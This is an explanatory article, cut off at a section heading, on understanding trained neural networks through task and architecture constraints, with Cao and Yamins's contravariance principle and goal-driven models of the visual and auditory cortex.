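# Explaining deep neural networks by the constraints on their solutions

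## What does it mean to understand a neural network through its constraints?

The constraint-based approach tries to explain a trained deep neural network by working out which properties its task and design require of any network that succeeds. A deep neural network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure sets from examples. The people who build one can read every number in it and still not be able to explain how it tells a cat from a dog. Most attempts at an explanation examine the parts of the finished network. The constraint-based approach starts with the problem the network had to solve and narrows down the internal arrangements that could have solved it.

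Rosa Cao, a philosopher, and Daniel Yamins, a psychologist and computer scientist, both at Stanford University, named the approach "constraint-based intelligibility" in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), a paper about network models of the brain. The title of the journal version, *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2* (2024), uses "functional intelligibility" instead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) mathematically formalized the central claim that harder tasks leave fewer and more similar solutions.

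### Units, weights and training

A network consists of units, each of which does a small calculation. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. One common activation function, the rectifier, replaces negative sums with zero. A rectified unit with inputs x₁, x₂, …, weights w₁, w₂, … and bias b therefore has the output

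max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

A unit's behaviour depends on its weights. Suppose the inputs are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, the weights are +1 and −1, and the bias is zero. The unit is active only where the left pixel is brighter than the right one, so it works as a crude edge detector. With weights of +½ and +½, the same unit measures average brightness.

Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the image, each later layer takes in the activity of the layer before it, and the last gives the answer, such as one score per category. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, the same small set of weights (a filter) applies at every position in the image. The activation function has to be nonlinear. Yamins notes in *An Optimization-Based Approach to Understanding Sensory Systems* that a chain of linear steps amounts to one linear step, so extra layers would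 otherwise add nothing. A layer's representation is the pattern of activity it produces across a set of inputs.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Yamins describes any trained network by three things:

- The architecture class A is the set of networks that the designer allows: how many layers, how wide, with what wiring and what operations.
- The objective, or loss, is a function L that gives each network a in A a number L(a), its error on the task.
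- The learning rule R turns one network into another with less error, so that, at least statistically, L(R(a)) < L(a) until no improvement remains.

The usual learning rule is gradient descent. At each step, the computer calculates how slightly increasing each weight would change the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, dw/dt = −λ∇L, where w is all the weights, ∇L is the slope of the error and λ is the step size. Perfect training would end at the network with the lowest error in the class, argmin L(a). In practice, training can stop before reaching that network or settle in a local minimum, where every small step increases the error.

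This list omits the training data. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on modelling altered states of consciousness, counts them as a fourth design choice. Yamins treats them as part of the objective, which is reasonable because error is always measured on some set of examples. But this makes the description look shorter than it is. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the awkward possibility that an account of vision might have to include all of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

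### Why a list of weights is not yet understanding

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but describing the same network after training takes millions of weights. Programmers understand the code and teach it to students, yet nobody can tell from reading the weights why the network classified a photograph as a cat, even though no information is missing. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, points out that a network is entirely transparent in one sense, because anyone with access can inspect all its parameters and activity and write down the exact function it computes.

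Lillicrap and Kording think compression is missing. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go, and any short list leaves out a great deal that matters for playing well. Image networks look more like Go. Engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed versions were unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording suggest this is because most of what such a network contains comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary detail. For example, no principle would let anyone derive that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children and clowns.

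Lillicrap and Kording advise studying the architecture, objective and learning rule, and giving up, at least for now, on a compact account of the trained network. Thompson is less willing to require that an explanation be compact, because the true explanation may be complex and because what scientists find intelligible changes as their tools improve. Lillicrap and Kording themselves acknowledge that someone may yet find a readable intermediate language for trained networks.

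Even so, a recipe on its own explains little. Someone can run the hundred lines of code without knowing whether edge detectors will appear in the first layer, or whether they would appear again from different random starting weights. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* notes that only certain sets of weights let a network do well on real photographs, and comes closer to the question that matters by asking what essential properties those sets share.

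### Two routes to intelligibility

For Cao and Yamins, a system is intelligible to a person who grasps how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it. The test is whether the person can work out, without running the system, what would change if something about it were different.

One way to understand a neural network is to work from the bottom up, explaining its behaviour through its parts. In the best case, there is a short formula that a trained person can read at a glance. Where no formula exists, a functional decomposition may be enough, in which we divide the system into subsystems that each perform a recognisable sub-task. For example, we might say that one area detects edges, which help to identify objects. The other way is to work from the top down, starting from what the system had to achieve and the means available to it, and inferring which features any successful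 system of that kind would need, or at least be likely to have.

Neuroscientists have applied both routes to the same cells, in an area at the back of the brain called V1 or primary visual cortex. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that many cells there respond to edges and bars of a particular orientation. Later work condensed their findings into the Gabor filter:

g(x, y; f, θ) ∝ exp[−(x² + y²)/2] · exp[2πi f (x cos θ + y sin θ)].

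Here x and y are positions in the image, f is a frequency and θ an orientation. The first factor is a smooth round bump that fades away from the centre, so the cell is sensitive to one small patch of the image. The second factor is a wave (the i combines a cosine and a sine wave in one expression), which lays light and dark stripes across the patch. The cell's response is the sum of the image multiplied by the filter at each point, passed through a simple nonlinearity such as rectification. A model of V1 uses a bank of these filters, covering many frequencies and orientations.

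We can predict much of a filter's behavior without running it. Stripes aligned with the filter's own stripes produce a strong response. When the stripes are turned by 90 degrees, the positive and negative contributions cancel. One line of algebra covers the angles in between. For stripes of the matching width, turned by an angle Δ, the response falls to very nearly exp[−8π²f² sin²(Δ/2)] of its maximum. With f = 0.5, that is about 71% at 15 degrees and 27% at 30 degrees. A filter with stripes twice as wide (f = 0.25) is much less selective and keeps about 72% at 30 degrees. We can predict the effect of damage just as easily, since a bank without its near-vertical filters will be poor at detecting vertical edges.

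The formula has held up as a first description. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports Gabor-like receptive fields (maps of where light raises or lowers a cell's activity) across 14,504 neurons in mouse V1. But the formula falls short as a full account. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) recorded from 166 usable neurons in two awake monkeys looking at photographs and synthetic textures. A bank of Gabor filters predicted 45.6% of the explainable variance, the variation in response due to the image rather than to random fluctuation between trials.

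### The same filters from the top down

The formula also gives no hint of why V1 should contain filters like these and not some others. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, set out to answer that question. They assumed that the visual system builds each image I out of a stock of basic patterns φᵢ, with an activity aᵢ that sets how much of each pattern goes in. They then looked for the patterns and activities that minimise

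E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels and σ is a scaling constant. The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the patterns add up to the original image. The second is a charge for activity, and the constant λ sets its weight against the first. With S(a) = log(1 + a²), one of the charges they tried, and σ = 1, two units with activity 1 each cost 2 log 2, or about 1.39. One unit with activity √2 has the same total squared activity and costs log 3, about 1.10. So the objective favours a sparse code, in which a few units carry each image and the rest stay near zero.

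Olshausen and Field began with 192 random patterns and trained them on 16-by-16-pixel images cut from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. For each image, the program found the best activities for the current patterns, and after every 100 images it adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce E. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the patterns had become small, oriented, striped patches much like Gabor filters, although no one had built the Gabor formula into the program.

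The controls are as informative as the main result. Principal components analysis, a standard method that also finds patterns for rebuilding images but does not reward sparseness, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly don't resemble any known cell. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not enough by itself. The exact form of the sparseness term S mattered little, since three different choices gave similar results, but the images mattered a lot. When Olshausen and Field used artificial images made of scattered single pixels, the same procedure learned single pixels, and from images made of gratings it learned gratings. They conclude that two objectives alone account for the main spatial properties of these cells, but the result also depends on the photographs. They more or less grant this when they remark that natural images contain localised, oriented structures.

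Knowing the objective lets a person reason about changes that the Gabor formula does not cover. The filters should be different if the surroundings are different, or if the pressure for sparseness is removed. The objective explains why filters of this kind exist, while the formula describes only what a given filter responds to. However, the objective gives a less precise account of the filters. The learned patterns only resemble Gabor filters, and they were somewhat stubbier than the receptive fields of real cells, with an average length-to-width ratio of 1.3 compared with roughly 2.

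Cao and Yamins extend this reasoning by treating V1 as the front end of a deeper system that has to recognise objects. Cadena and colleagues offer some support. The fifth layer of a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories predicted 51.6% of the explainable variance in their V1 recordings, six percentage points more than the Gabor bank. The gain was real but modest, and nearly half the explainable variance remained unaccounted for. They also did not compare the network with sparse coding, which nobody had yet turned into a model that could predict V1 responses to natural images.

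This style of explanation is older than neural networks. Biologists have long explained traits by what they are for, and Cao and Yamins acknowledge that the mode of explanation is not new. The vision scientist David Marr held that describing a mechanism's function also explains why it has certain features. Researchers in the efficient coding tradition, on which the sparse-coding work is based, derive the properties of sensory cells from the statistics of natural signals and the resources needed to transmit them. The most direct predecessor is goal-driven modelling, in which researchers train a network on a task an animal performs and only afterwards compare it with recordings from the animal's brain.

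### Cutting down the space of networks

In the top-down route, a *solution* is a setting of a network's parameters that performs the task to a stated standard, and the *solution set* contains every solution available to a given architecture for a given task. A *behavioural constraint* is a requirement on what the network must do, such as sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. An *architectural constraint* is a limit on how the network can do the task, set by its depth, width, wiring and available operations. *Training bias* is the tendency of a learning procedure to find some solutions rather than others that perform equally well.

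A small example shows how constraints interact. A unit with two weights, no bias and no rectifier outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every possible version of this unit is a point on a plane, with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis. Suppose the unit must output 2 when both inputs are 1. This behavioural constraint leaves only the points on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. There are still infinitely many solutions, and all of them perform the task perfectly.

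If the architecture forces the two weights to be equal, much as a convolutional layer forces different positions to share weights, the line of solutions shrinks to the single point (1, 1). Making the task harder by also requiring an output of 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0 leaves the same single solution. Without either constraint, training determines which solution is reached. Gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts here, so it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but from (1, −1) to (2, 0). The two trained units do the original task equally well, but on the inputs 1 and 0 the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.

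A real network's map has millions of dimensions, so nobody can draw its solution set. Counting solutions is also complicated, because reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the behaviour. A useful count has to ignore such differences. Cao and Yamins describe two extremes for the solutions that remain. At one extreme, there is a single peak of good performance, and every good solution is close to it. The task and the architecture then explain the trained network's features, because no network of that kind could have succeeded without them. At the other extreme, there are many peaks, far apart. The task then explains only why the network works, and its particular features are largely an accident of where training began and which way it went.

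## What is the argument that constraints explain a network's internals?

Cao and Yamins think that demanding tasks lie close to the extreme with a single peak, so that such a task explains much of what is inside any system that performs it. Their argument has five steps:

1. To explain something is to show what it depends on.
2. The form of an evolved or trained system can depend on what the system had to do.
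3. Where only a few forms would have worked, the task explains why the system has this form and not another.
4. The harder the task, the fewer the forms that work, and the more alike they are.
5. Recognising objects in natural scenes is a hard task.

If all five hold, a primate brain and an artificial network that both recognise objects well should be alike inside, and for the same reason.

### How a task can explain a form

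In a companion paper, *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 1*, Cao and Yamins discuss mechanistic explanation, which works from the bottom up by identifying a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised to produce the phenomenon. Part 2 adds a top-down route. A requirement can shape a system's parts only through some process, which is natural selection and learning in animals and training in networks. Cao and Yamins compare a network's architecture to anatomy, its objective to some goal that affects fitness, and its learning rule to evolution together with learning during life. They also liken choosing the number of layers to evolution and adjusting the weights to learning within one lifetime, though they admit this is an oversimplification.

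Anyone who thinks that only a mechanism can explain will reject this argument, regardless of the experimental results. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço and Poldrack offer five guidelines for debating that question, the first of which is "define 'explanation'". They argue that most of the disagreement is about the issues these guidelines cover.

The third step also covers cases between the two extremes. If nine in ten workable networks have edge detectors in their first layer, the task makes edge detectors likely but not necessary. Cao and Yamins still count this as an explanation.

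### The contravariance principle

The argument depends on when only a few forms can work. Cao and Yamins answer this with the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the less its solutions differ from one another. "Contravariant" means that one quantity falls as the other rises. The principle had its own section in the 2021 preprint and is in the title of the 2024 journal version. *Contravariance Theory* summarises that version with the condition that the size of the architecture stays fixed while the task gets harder.

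The comparison requires a fixed architecture because engineers tend to build larger networks for harder tasks, and a larger network has more weights and so more ways to vary. Otherwise, the comparison would be between solution sets in different weight spaces.

Cao and Yamins illustrate the principle with a thought experiment in which one network has to sort real photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and another only has to tell two simple geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background. Many networks could distinguish the shapes, including many that would be useless for anything else, but far fewer could sort the photographs. Primates can recognise objects in real scenes, so a network that can sort the photographs is more likely to resemble a primate's visual system. Choosing a harder task therefore makes it easier for a modeller to match a network to a brain.

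They then define difficulty. Task A is harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Writing S(A) for the set of solutions to A, this says that

S(A) ⊆ S(B),

which means that S(A) lies wholly inside S(B). A set that lies inside another cannot be the larger of the two, so the harder task can never have more solutions. The two-weight unit described earlier is an example, since a second required output cuts its line of solutions down to a single point.

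This reasoning uses no facts about brains or networks, and Cao and Yamins acknowledge that the principle is a tautology. Whether a tautology can explain anything is a separate dispute. The first question is how much of the fourth step the tautology covers.

### Which tasks does the definition rank?

The definition can be used to compare two tasks only when doing one guarantees doing the other. It doesn't determine whether playing Go is harder than translating French, because a system that can do either one may fail at the other.

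Cao and Yamins's own example is not nested as it stands. A network that sorts photographs has 1,000 outputs, none of which stands for "the first shape" or "the second shape", so it gives no answer to the shape task. This can be fixed by keeping the network's internal layers and fitting a simple new output to them that separates the two shapes. Most good image networks would probably pass that test, since Yamins reports that networks trained on ImageNet are useful starting points for many other visual tasks. But that is an empirical finding that the definition does not guarantee. The requirement to sort photographs does not rule out a network that responds identically to a grey square and a grey circle.

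A properly nested pair of tasks would use the same photographs for both, for example naming the breed of dog in a picture and saying only whether the picture shows a dog. Even then, success on the large task guarantees success on the small one only if the standard requires perfect accuracy or applies to each category separately. If the standard is 99% accuracy over 1,000 equally common categories, a network could meet it and still fail on every photograph in ten of them. If two of those ten are beagles and basset hounds, the network would fail the small task of telling those two breeds apart.

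The evidence that object recognition is hard also doesn't match the definition. Cao and Yamins point out that vision has to be selective enough to separate a huge variety of objects, and tolerant enough to recognise the same object from a new angle or distance. That does bear on how much the task demands. They add that researchers tried many designs that failed before they found one that worked, but failed attempts show how hard it is to find a solution, not how few solutions there are. If one in every million ten-digit codes opens a lock, a guess will almost certainly fail, even though 10,000 codes will open it.

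*Contravariance Theory* says that the earlier notions of difficulty and solution-set size are not mathematically specific. It replaces nesting with a count of the nonlinear units that a task forces a layer to use. For a given architecture, this count can rank any two tasks, even if neither contains the other.

### Fewer solutions need not be more alike

The tautology concerns the size of the solution set, but the conclusion about brains concerns similarity. Cao and Yamins conflate the two when they define the "dispersion" of a solution set as how large and variable the set of parameter settings can be.

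A set can become smaller while its members become more spread out. For example, the whole numbers from 0 to 10 make a set of eleven members, and two different members picked at random are 4 apart on average. Removing every number except 0 and 10 leaves only two members, which are 10 apart.

The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose a network has one input x, one hidden unit without a rectifier and one output, with the same weight u on both connections, so that the output is u²x. An easy task is to turn an input of 1 into any output between 0 and 4. Every u from −2 to 2 solves it, and two solutions picked at random differ by 4/3 on average. A harder task is to produce exactly 4 from the same input. Only u = 2 and u = −2 solve it, and they differ by 4.

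However, these two networks behave identically, since both compute 4x. Their hidden units differ only in sign, with activity 2x in one and −2x in the other. Whether the solutions moved closer together or further apart therefore depends on what one measures. In this example, the principle holds for behaviour but fails for weights, which Cao and Yamins use to define dispersion.

Real networks can show the same split. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained sets of 50 recurrent networks, in which activity carries over from one time step to the next, on tasks such as remembering the last signal on each of several channels. As they added channels, the networks' activity over time became more alike, but their weights grew further apart. They present the result as support for the contravariance principle,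 but only the change in activity supports it, and the change in weights is evidence against it. Their comparison of weights allows for units in a different order but not for flipped signs, so some of the extra distance may come from sign differences that don't affect what the networks compute. They also sampled only the solutions that training reached, which may be a biased sample of all possible solutions.

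The argument can get from fewer solutions to more similar ones only if the extra demands of a harder task remove unusual solutions more readily than typical ones. Cao and Yamins come close to stating this premise when they say that success at a hard task requires the right functional subcomponents in the right arrangement, so any two successful systems will be similar in functionally relevant ways. The premise is a claim about particular tasks and architectures. It does not follow from the definition of "harder", though it may well be true of object recognition.

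The tautology does imply something weaker but still useful. Every solution to the harder task is also a solution to the easy one, so any feature shared by all the easy task's solutions is shared by all the harder task's solutions too. The list of features that a task makes necessary can therefore grow as the task gets harder, but never shrink. For example, the members of {0, 10} are far apart, but both are multiples of ten, which is not true of all the numbers from 0 to 10.

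This weaker result may be enough to explain a single feature, such as edge detectors. One would have to show that the feature is on the list, but the solutions could differ wildly in other respects. Predicting that a whole network will resemble a whole brain requires the stronger premise.

### Advice for experiments

Cao and Yamins value the principle mainly as a guide to research, one that runs against common practice. Neuroscientists often start with the simplest version of a task, work out how the brain or a model does it, and then build up to more realistic versions. If easy tasks have many different solutions, this is a poor way to begin, because many models will fit the data from the simple task equally well.

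They recommend using the difficult, realistic task from the start, both to train the network and to choose the images shown to the animal and the model. The network may well score lower than it would on the simple task, but it is likely to be a better model. They acknowledge that realistic tasks make experimental controls harder to set up and consider this a real drawback.

In a full study, the researcher proposes a behaviour that might have shaped some part of the brain, trains networks of a plausible architecture to perform it, and compares their internals with large-scale brain recordings. A good match counts as evidence only if it is substantially better than the match for control models, such as those built by hand or trained on other tasks.

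Cao and Yamins suggest that constraints can also be tightened by keeping the task simple and shrinking the network until it is only just large enough. They cite the fruit fly, where a small and apparently near-optimal circuit tracks the animal's heading. But Huang and colleagues found that larger recurrent networks were more alike than smaller ones in behaviour, activity and weights. Both claims could be true, because a small network may have fewer possible solutions while training leads large networks more reliably to the same kind. Still, shrinking a network may not make the results more consistent.

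### Four evolutionary histories

For a brain, how many forms would have worked is a question about evolution. Cao and Yamins distinguish four cases, based on what was possible and what evolved.

| Case | What could have met the requirement | What evolved | Should a model that does the task resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One form, by one evolutionary path | That form | Yes |
| Convergent | Only similar forms, by several paths | Similar forms in distant lineages | Yes |
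| Contingent | Several different forms | Only one of them | No reason to expect it |
| Multiple | Several different forms | More than one of them | No reason to expect it |

Swimming fins are an example of convergence. They evolved separately in several lineages and are alike in the ways that matter for swimming, though not in every detail. In the unique and convergent cases, the constraints allow no other kind of solution, so a network that does the task should end up with something like the brain's. In the contingent and multiple cases, the network could just as well arrive at a solution that never evolved, or at one found in some other animal.

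The unique and contingent cases look the same to a biologist, who in both finds one solution in one group of related animals. In either case, the solution may have lasted for many millions of years. Biologists usually read such persistence as a sign of strong selection, but a contingent solution lasts only because the lineage has no easy way to change it.

A trained network helps here because it is a fresh attempt at the task from a different starting point. If ten quite different forms were equally likely, two independent attempts would agree only one time in ten, so agreement between a network and a brain is evidence that there were fewer than ten. This inference requires the attempts to be independent. Cao and Yamins stress that the best models came from computer-vision researchers who wanted to win image-labelling contests and had little interest in the brain, but they concede that the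 designs go back to people inspired by neuroscience. Yamins traces convolutional networks to the ideas of Hubel and Wiesel, who discovered the edge-sensitive cells in V1. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the shared architecture rather than the task.

In the unique case, evolution might have had only one path open because the task allows no other form, or because the animals' genes and development allowed no other. A network has no genes, so if the restriction came from the animals' biology, nothing makes the network develop the same form. Cao and Yamins accept that such a model would not tell us much about the brain.

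### The no-miracles argument

Cao and Yamins reason not only from a hard task to a resemblance, but also from the resemblance to the claim that the constraints were the right ones. Networks trained only to label photographs predict activity in several of the brain's visual areas, though nobody used brain recordings to set their weights. If the task and the architecture had nothing to do with why those areas respond as they do, this success would be an extraordinary coincidence.

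The argument is modeled on a debate about science in general. Instrumentalists regard theories as tools for prediction and point out that many successful theories of the past were false. Realists reply with the no-miracles argument, which holds that the success of current theories would be a miracle if they captured nothing real.

Cao and Yamins compare the networks with Maxwell's equations. The equations summarise measurements of electricity and magnetism, and two constants from those measurements fix the speed of an electromagnetic wave:

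c = 1/√(μ₀ε₀) ≈ 3 × 10⁸ metres per second.

This is the speed of light, which nobody had put into the equations. When a model correctly predicts something it wasn't fitted to, that suggests a real connection between the prediction and what the scientist did fit. The modeller fitted the networks to the task, and they also matched the brain without being fitted to it.

The comparison overstates how well the networks predict brain activity. Maxwell's equations give the speed of light exactly, but Yamins estimates that the best models of these visual areas predict about 65% of the reliable response to still images.

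The comparison with DNA shows the structure of the argument better. It comes from the philosopher Ronald Giere's account of how Watson and Crick could trust their model of the molecule. Their evidence was a pattern of spots on X-ray photographs. Scientists knew enough to say that a molecule like the model would very probably produce that pattern, and that a molecule unlike it very probably would not. Both judgements are necessary. If almost any molecule could produce the pattern, it would not be evidence for the model.

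In the terms of probability, the match between network and brain supports the hypothesis that the constraints are relevant to the extent that

P(match | constraints relevant) / P(match | constraints irrelevant)

is large. The weak point is the bottom of the fraction. In the first version of their preprint, Cao and Yamins report an objection by the philosopher Colin Howson, that the no-miracles argument works only if a false theory is very unlikely to succeed, and that the realist may not be entitled to assume this. The revised version says only that the argument's status is controversial.

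Researchers can test the assumption for networks, though not for theories in general. Cao and Yamins point to control models that predicted the recordings less well, including untrained networks and layers that correspond to the wrong brain area. If a good match were easy to get, these controls should have matched well too. This is a fair but partial answer to Howson, and a better one than realists can usually give. But the controls also make a match seem less miraculous. *Contravariance Theory* notes that untrained networks with good architectures often predict brain activity substantially better than chance, so only the improvement from training is evidence that the task is important.

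The starting odds also matter. Suppose a match has a 90% chance if the constraints are relevant and a 5% chance if they are not. Someone who began 50% confident that the constraints are relevant should end up about 95% confident, while someone who began at 1% should reach only about 15%. The argument will therefore raise confidence much more among people who already found the task a plausible influence on the brain than among sceptics.

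The argument could also become circular. Cao and Yamins use the difficulty of object recognition to explain why networks match the brain, and they also say that accurate predictions make it more likely that the task and constraints are the right ones. Each inference is reasonable by itself, but using both requires evidence of difficulty that does not come from the match. The best evidence Cao and Yamins have is the requirement that vision be both selective and tolerant.

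### Where the argument does not apply

Cao and Yamins call their strategy a heuristic and do not claim that any task has a unique solution. The strategy relies on what they call methodological adaptationism, the working assumption that selection for a stable way of life produced the feature under study. They defend this assumption on practical grounds. If it is false for a given feature, that feature arose by accident and cannot be explained in this way.

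Several things could make it false. A trait can spread through a population by drift, which is random change in how common a gene is, even if the trait doesn't help the animals that have it. Path dependence can preserve an early feature because later changes build on it. Some requirements are so easy that very different brains would meet them equally well. A modeller may also leave out restrictions that an animal faces, such as a limited energy supply, the speed of nerve cells and the proteins available for building them. Some of these can be added to the model, for instance as a penalty on the total length of wiring.

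Neither evolution nor training reliably finds the best solution. Cao and Yamins hope that a good model will fail in the same ways as the animal. That would require the model to have a realistic learning rule and starting point as well as a realistic task, and a young monkey does not learn to see by gradient descent on a million labelled photographs.

Object recognition may constrain a network's internals less than the argument suggests. Yamins notes that very deep networks and shallower ones with more complicated local wiring score roughly the same on ImageNet. In work on how rodents recognise shapes with their whiskers, several distinct architectures did about equally well. When this happens, Yamins treats each type of successful network as a separate hypothesis about the brain, and suggests finding the stimuli on which their predictions differ most and showing those to the animal.

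## Do networks trained only on a task come to resemble the brain?

Networks trained only on a task do come to resemble the brain to some extent. Networks that learn to label photographs or recognise words predict activity in the corresponding parts of the brain better than most models that neuroscientists designed by hand. But much of that activity remains unexplained, and among the most accurate image networks, greater accuracy no longer brings a closer match to the brain.

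### How the experiment works

Goal-driven modelling follows a fixed procedure:

1. Train a network on a task the animal performs, such as naming the object in a photograph. No brain data enter at this stage.
2. Freeze the weights.
3. Show the same set of new images to the animal and to the network. Record the response of every neuron and of every unit in one layer.
4. For each neuron, use some of the images to find the weighted sum of units that comes closest to its responses.
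5. Use that weighted sum to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images, and compare the predictions with the recordings.

If fⱼ(x) is the activity of unit j for image x, the predicted response of the neuron is

r̂(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ fⱼ(x),

and the fourth step changes only the βs. The score is the squared correlation between predicted and measured responses, divided by the explainable share of the neuron's variance. If the squared correlation is 0.3 and 60% of the variance is explainable, the score is 50%.

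Nobody knows in advance which unit corresponds to which neuron, so some fitting is unavoidable. Yamins argues that the network's own weights, however many there are, should not count as free parameters, because training on the task set them before anyone looked at neural data. Only the βs are free, and the test on new images guards against overfitting them. Researchers also choose which layer to use, so careful studies make that choice on separate data. How flexible the map from units to neurons should be is a further question about how to measure similarity.

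### The founding result

For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from two macaques, at 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and 128 sites in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, including boats, chairs and faces. The objects varied in size, position and angle, and the backgrounds were unrelated to the category.

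The study began with thousands of small networks of one to three layers. A program drew their filter weights at random, within limits set by some of the 57 adjustable design settings, and searched over those settings instead of training the weights by gradient descent. Among 2,016 networks with random settings, those that categorised objects better also tended to predict IT responses better, with a correlation of 0.55. Among 2,043 networks from a search for good categorisation, the correlation rose to 0.78. The best of these predicted IT responses as well as the best networks from a search that aimed directly at predicting them.

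Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network. They chose its design using a separate set of images with different objects and backgrounds. The network categorised the test objects about as well as people did. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model.

One possible explanation for this success is that IT neurons simply signal categories, in which case anything that categorises well would match them. To test this, the researchers used "ideal observers", hypothetical models with perfect knowledge of the category labels. These predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and they predicted almost nothing in V4. Each layer of the network predicted IT better than the one before it, but the third layer predicted V4 best, at 51.7%, although nobody had selected that layer for any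 purpose of its own. The best hand-built model of V4 reached 34.1%.

The study did not include an untrained copy of the final network, a control that later became standard. The closest substitute is the set of 2,016 random networks, which shows that architectures of the same general type can fit IT well or badly.

### The same experiment on hearing

In *A task-optimized neural network replicates human auditory behavior* (2018), Kell, Yamins and colleagues trained a network on two-second clips of speech and music with background noise. The network had to identify which of 587 words occurred in the middle of a speech clip, and which of 41 genres a music clip belonged to. Its accuracy on words varied with the type and level of noise much as people's did (r² = 0.92), although it was not trained on human answers.

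The brain data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. People in the scanner heard 165 everyday sounds, most of them neither speech nor music. The network explained 69.9% of the variance in a typical voxel of auditory cortex, compared with 55.1% for a standard hand-built model, a bank of filters for changes in pitch and loudness over time. The same network with random weights did worse than both, so the trained network's accuracy did not come from its architecture alone.

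Middle layers best predicted primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, and deeper layers best predicted the areas around it. This ordering may not come from training on the task, because the random network's fit rose and fell across its layers in much the same way as the trained network's (r = 0.88). The evidence that training affects the ordering is better in vision. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on many tasks and found that V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1 did, whereas both areas matched the same layer in the untrained network.

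Kell and colleagues had examined only one type of network. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) compared nine published networks and ten of their own with brain scans of 28 people. All ten of their own matched the scans better than the hand-built filters, but only about half of the published ones did, and some of the rest did much worse than the filters despite performing well at the tasks they were designed for. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, every network did worse than the filters. A good match in this setting therefore requires training, but success at an arbitrary audio task is not enough.

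### Using networks to answer "why" questions

Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, propose a use for these networks that does not require a near-perfect match with the brain. To study why people have an odd perceptual trait, researchers can train the same architecture on several tasks and see which networks develop the trait. If it appears only after training on one of the tasks, the demands of that task may be the reason people have it.

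Face recognition is the best example. People find faces much harder to recognise upside down, and the loss is larger than for most other objects. Psychologists have long taken this inversion effect as a sign that the brain processes faces in a special way. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition*, trained some networks to tell individual people apart and others to categorise objects. Only the networks trained to identify people showed the inversion effect.

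The object networks were trained on fewer faces than the identity networks. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers trained another network to categorise objects and detect faces, with as much exposure to faces as the identity networks had. It still lacked the effect. Training on many upright faces is therefore not enough, and the network has to tell them apart.

Researchers trained two more networks to test whether the inversion effect is specific to faces. One learned to distinguish car models, and it was less accurate when the cars were upside down. The other learned to identify people from inverted photographs, and it was less accurate on upright faces. The inversion effect thus seems to result from learning to make fine distinctions among things that nearly always appear the same way up, as most people do with faces.

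The experiment shows that this kind of training is enough to produce the inversion effect in one family of architectures. It does not show that children acquire the effect in the same way, since other causes could also be sufficient. The need to identify people may explain the inversion effect without explaining why the brain has regions that respond mostly to faces. Prince et al. (2024) found units that matched face-, body-, scene- and word-selective regions in a network that had learned without category labels.

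Researchers can also keep the task the same and change the training environment. Tuckute and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise speech in background noise predicted auditory cortex better than networks trained on speech in quiet, perhaps because animals also have to hear in noise. Similarly, McDermott (2021) reports in lecture slides that networks behaved like human listeners only after training on natural tasks and sounds, with a realistic simulation of the inner ear.

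A comparison of this kind can only identify the best of the tasks it includes. For example, several tasks have been proposed to explain the dorsal stream, a visual pathway involved in seeing motion and guiding action. According to *STSBench* (2026), Mineault and colleagues compared a network trained to recognise actions with one trained to estimate the viewer's own movement, and concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating the viewer's movement. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (2026) instead favours predicting the next moment's input from the recent past. A network trained this way developed sensitivity to overall motion like that of the motion area MT. The two answers may be compatible, since anyone who can predict the next view must in some sense know how they are moving. But neither comparison rules out a third objective that would do as well.

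### Better scores, worse fits

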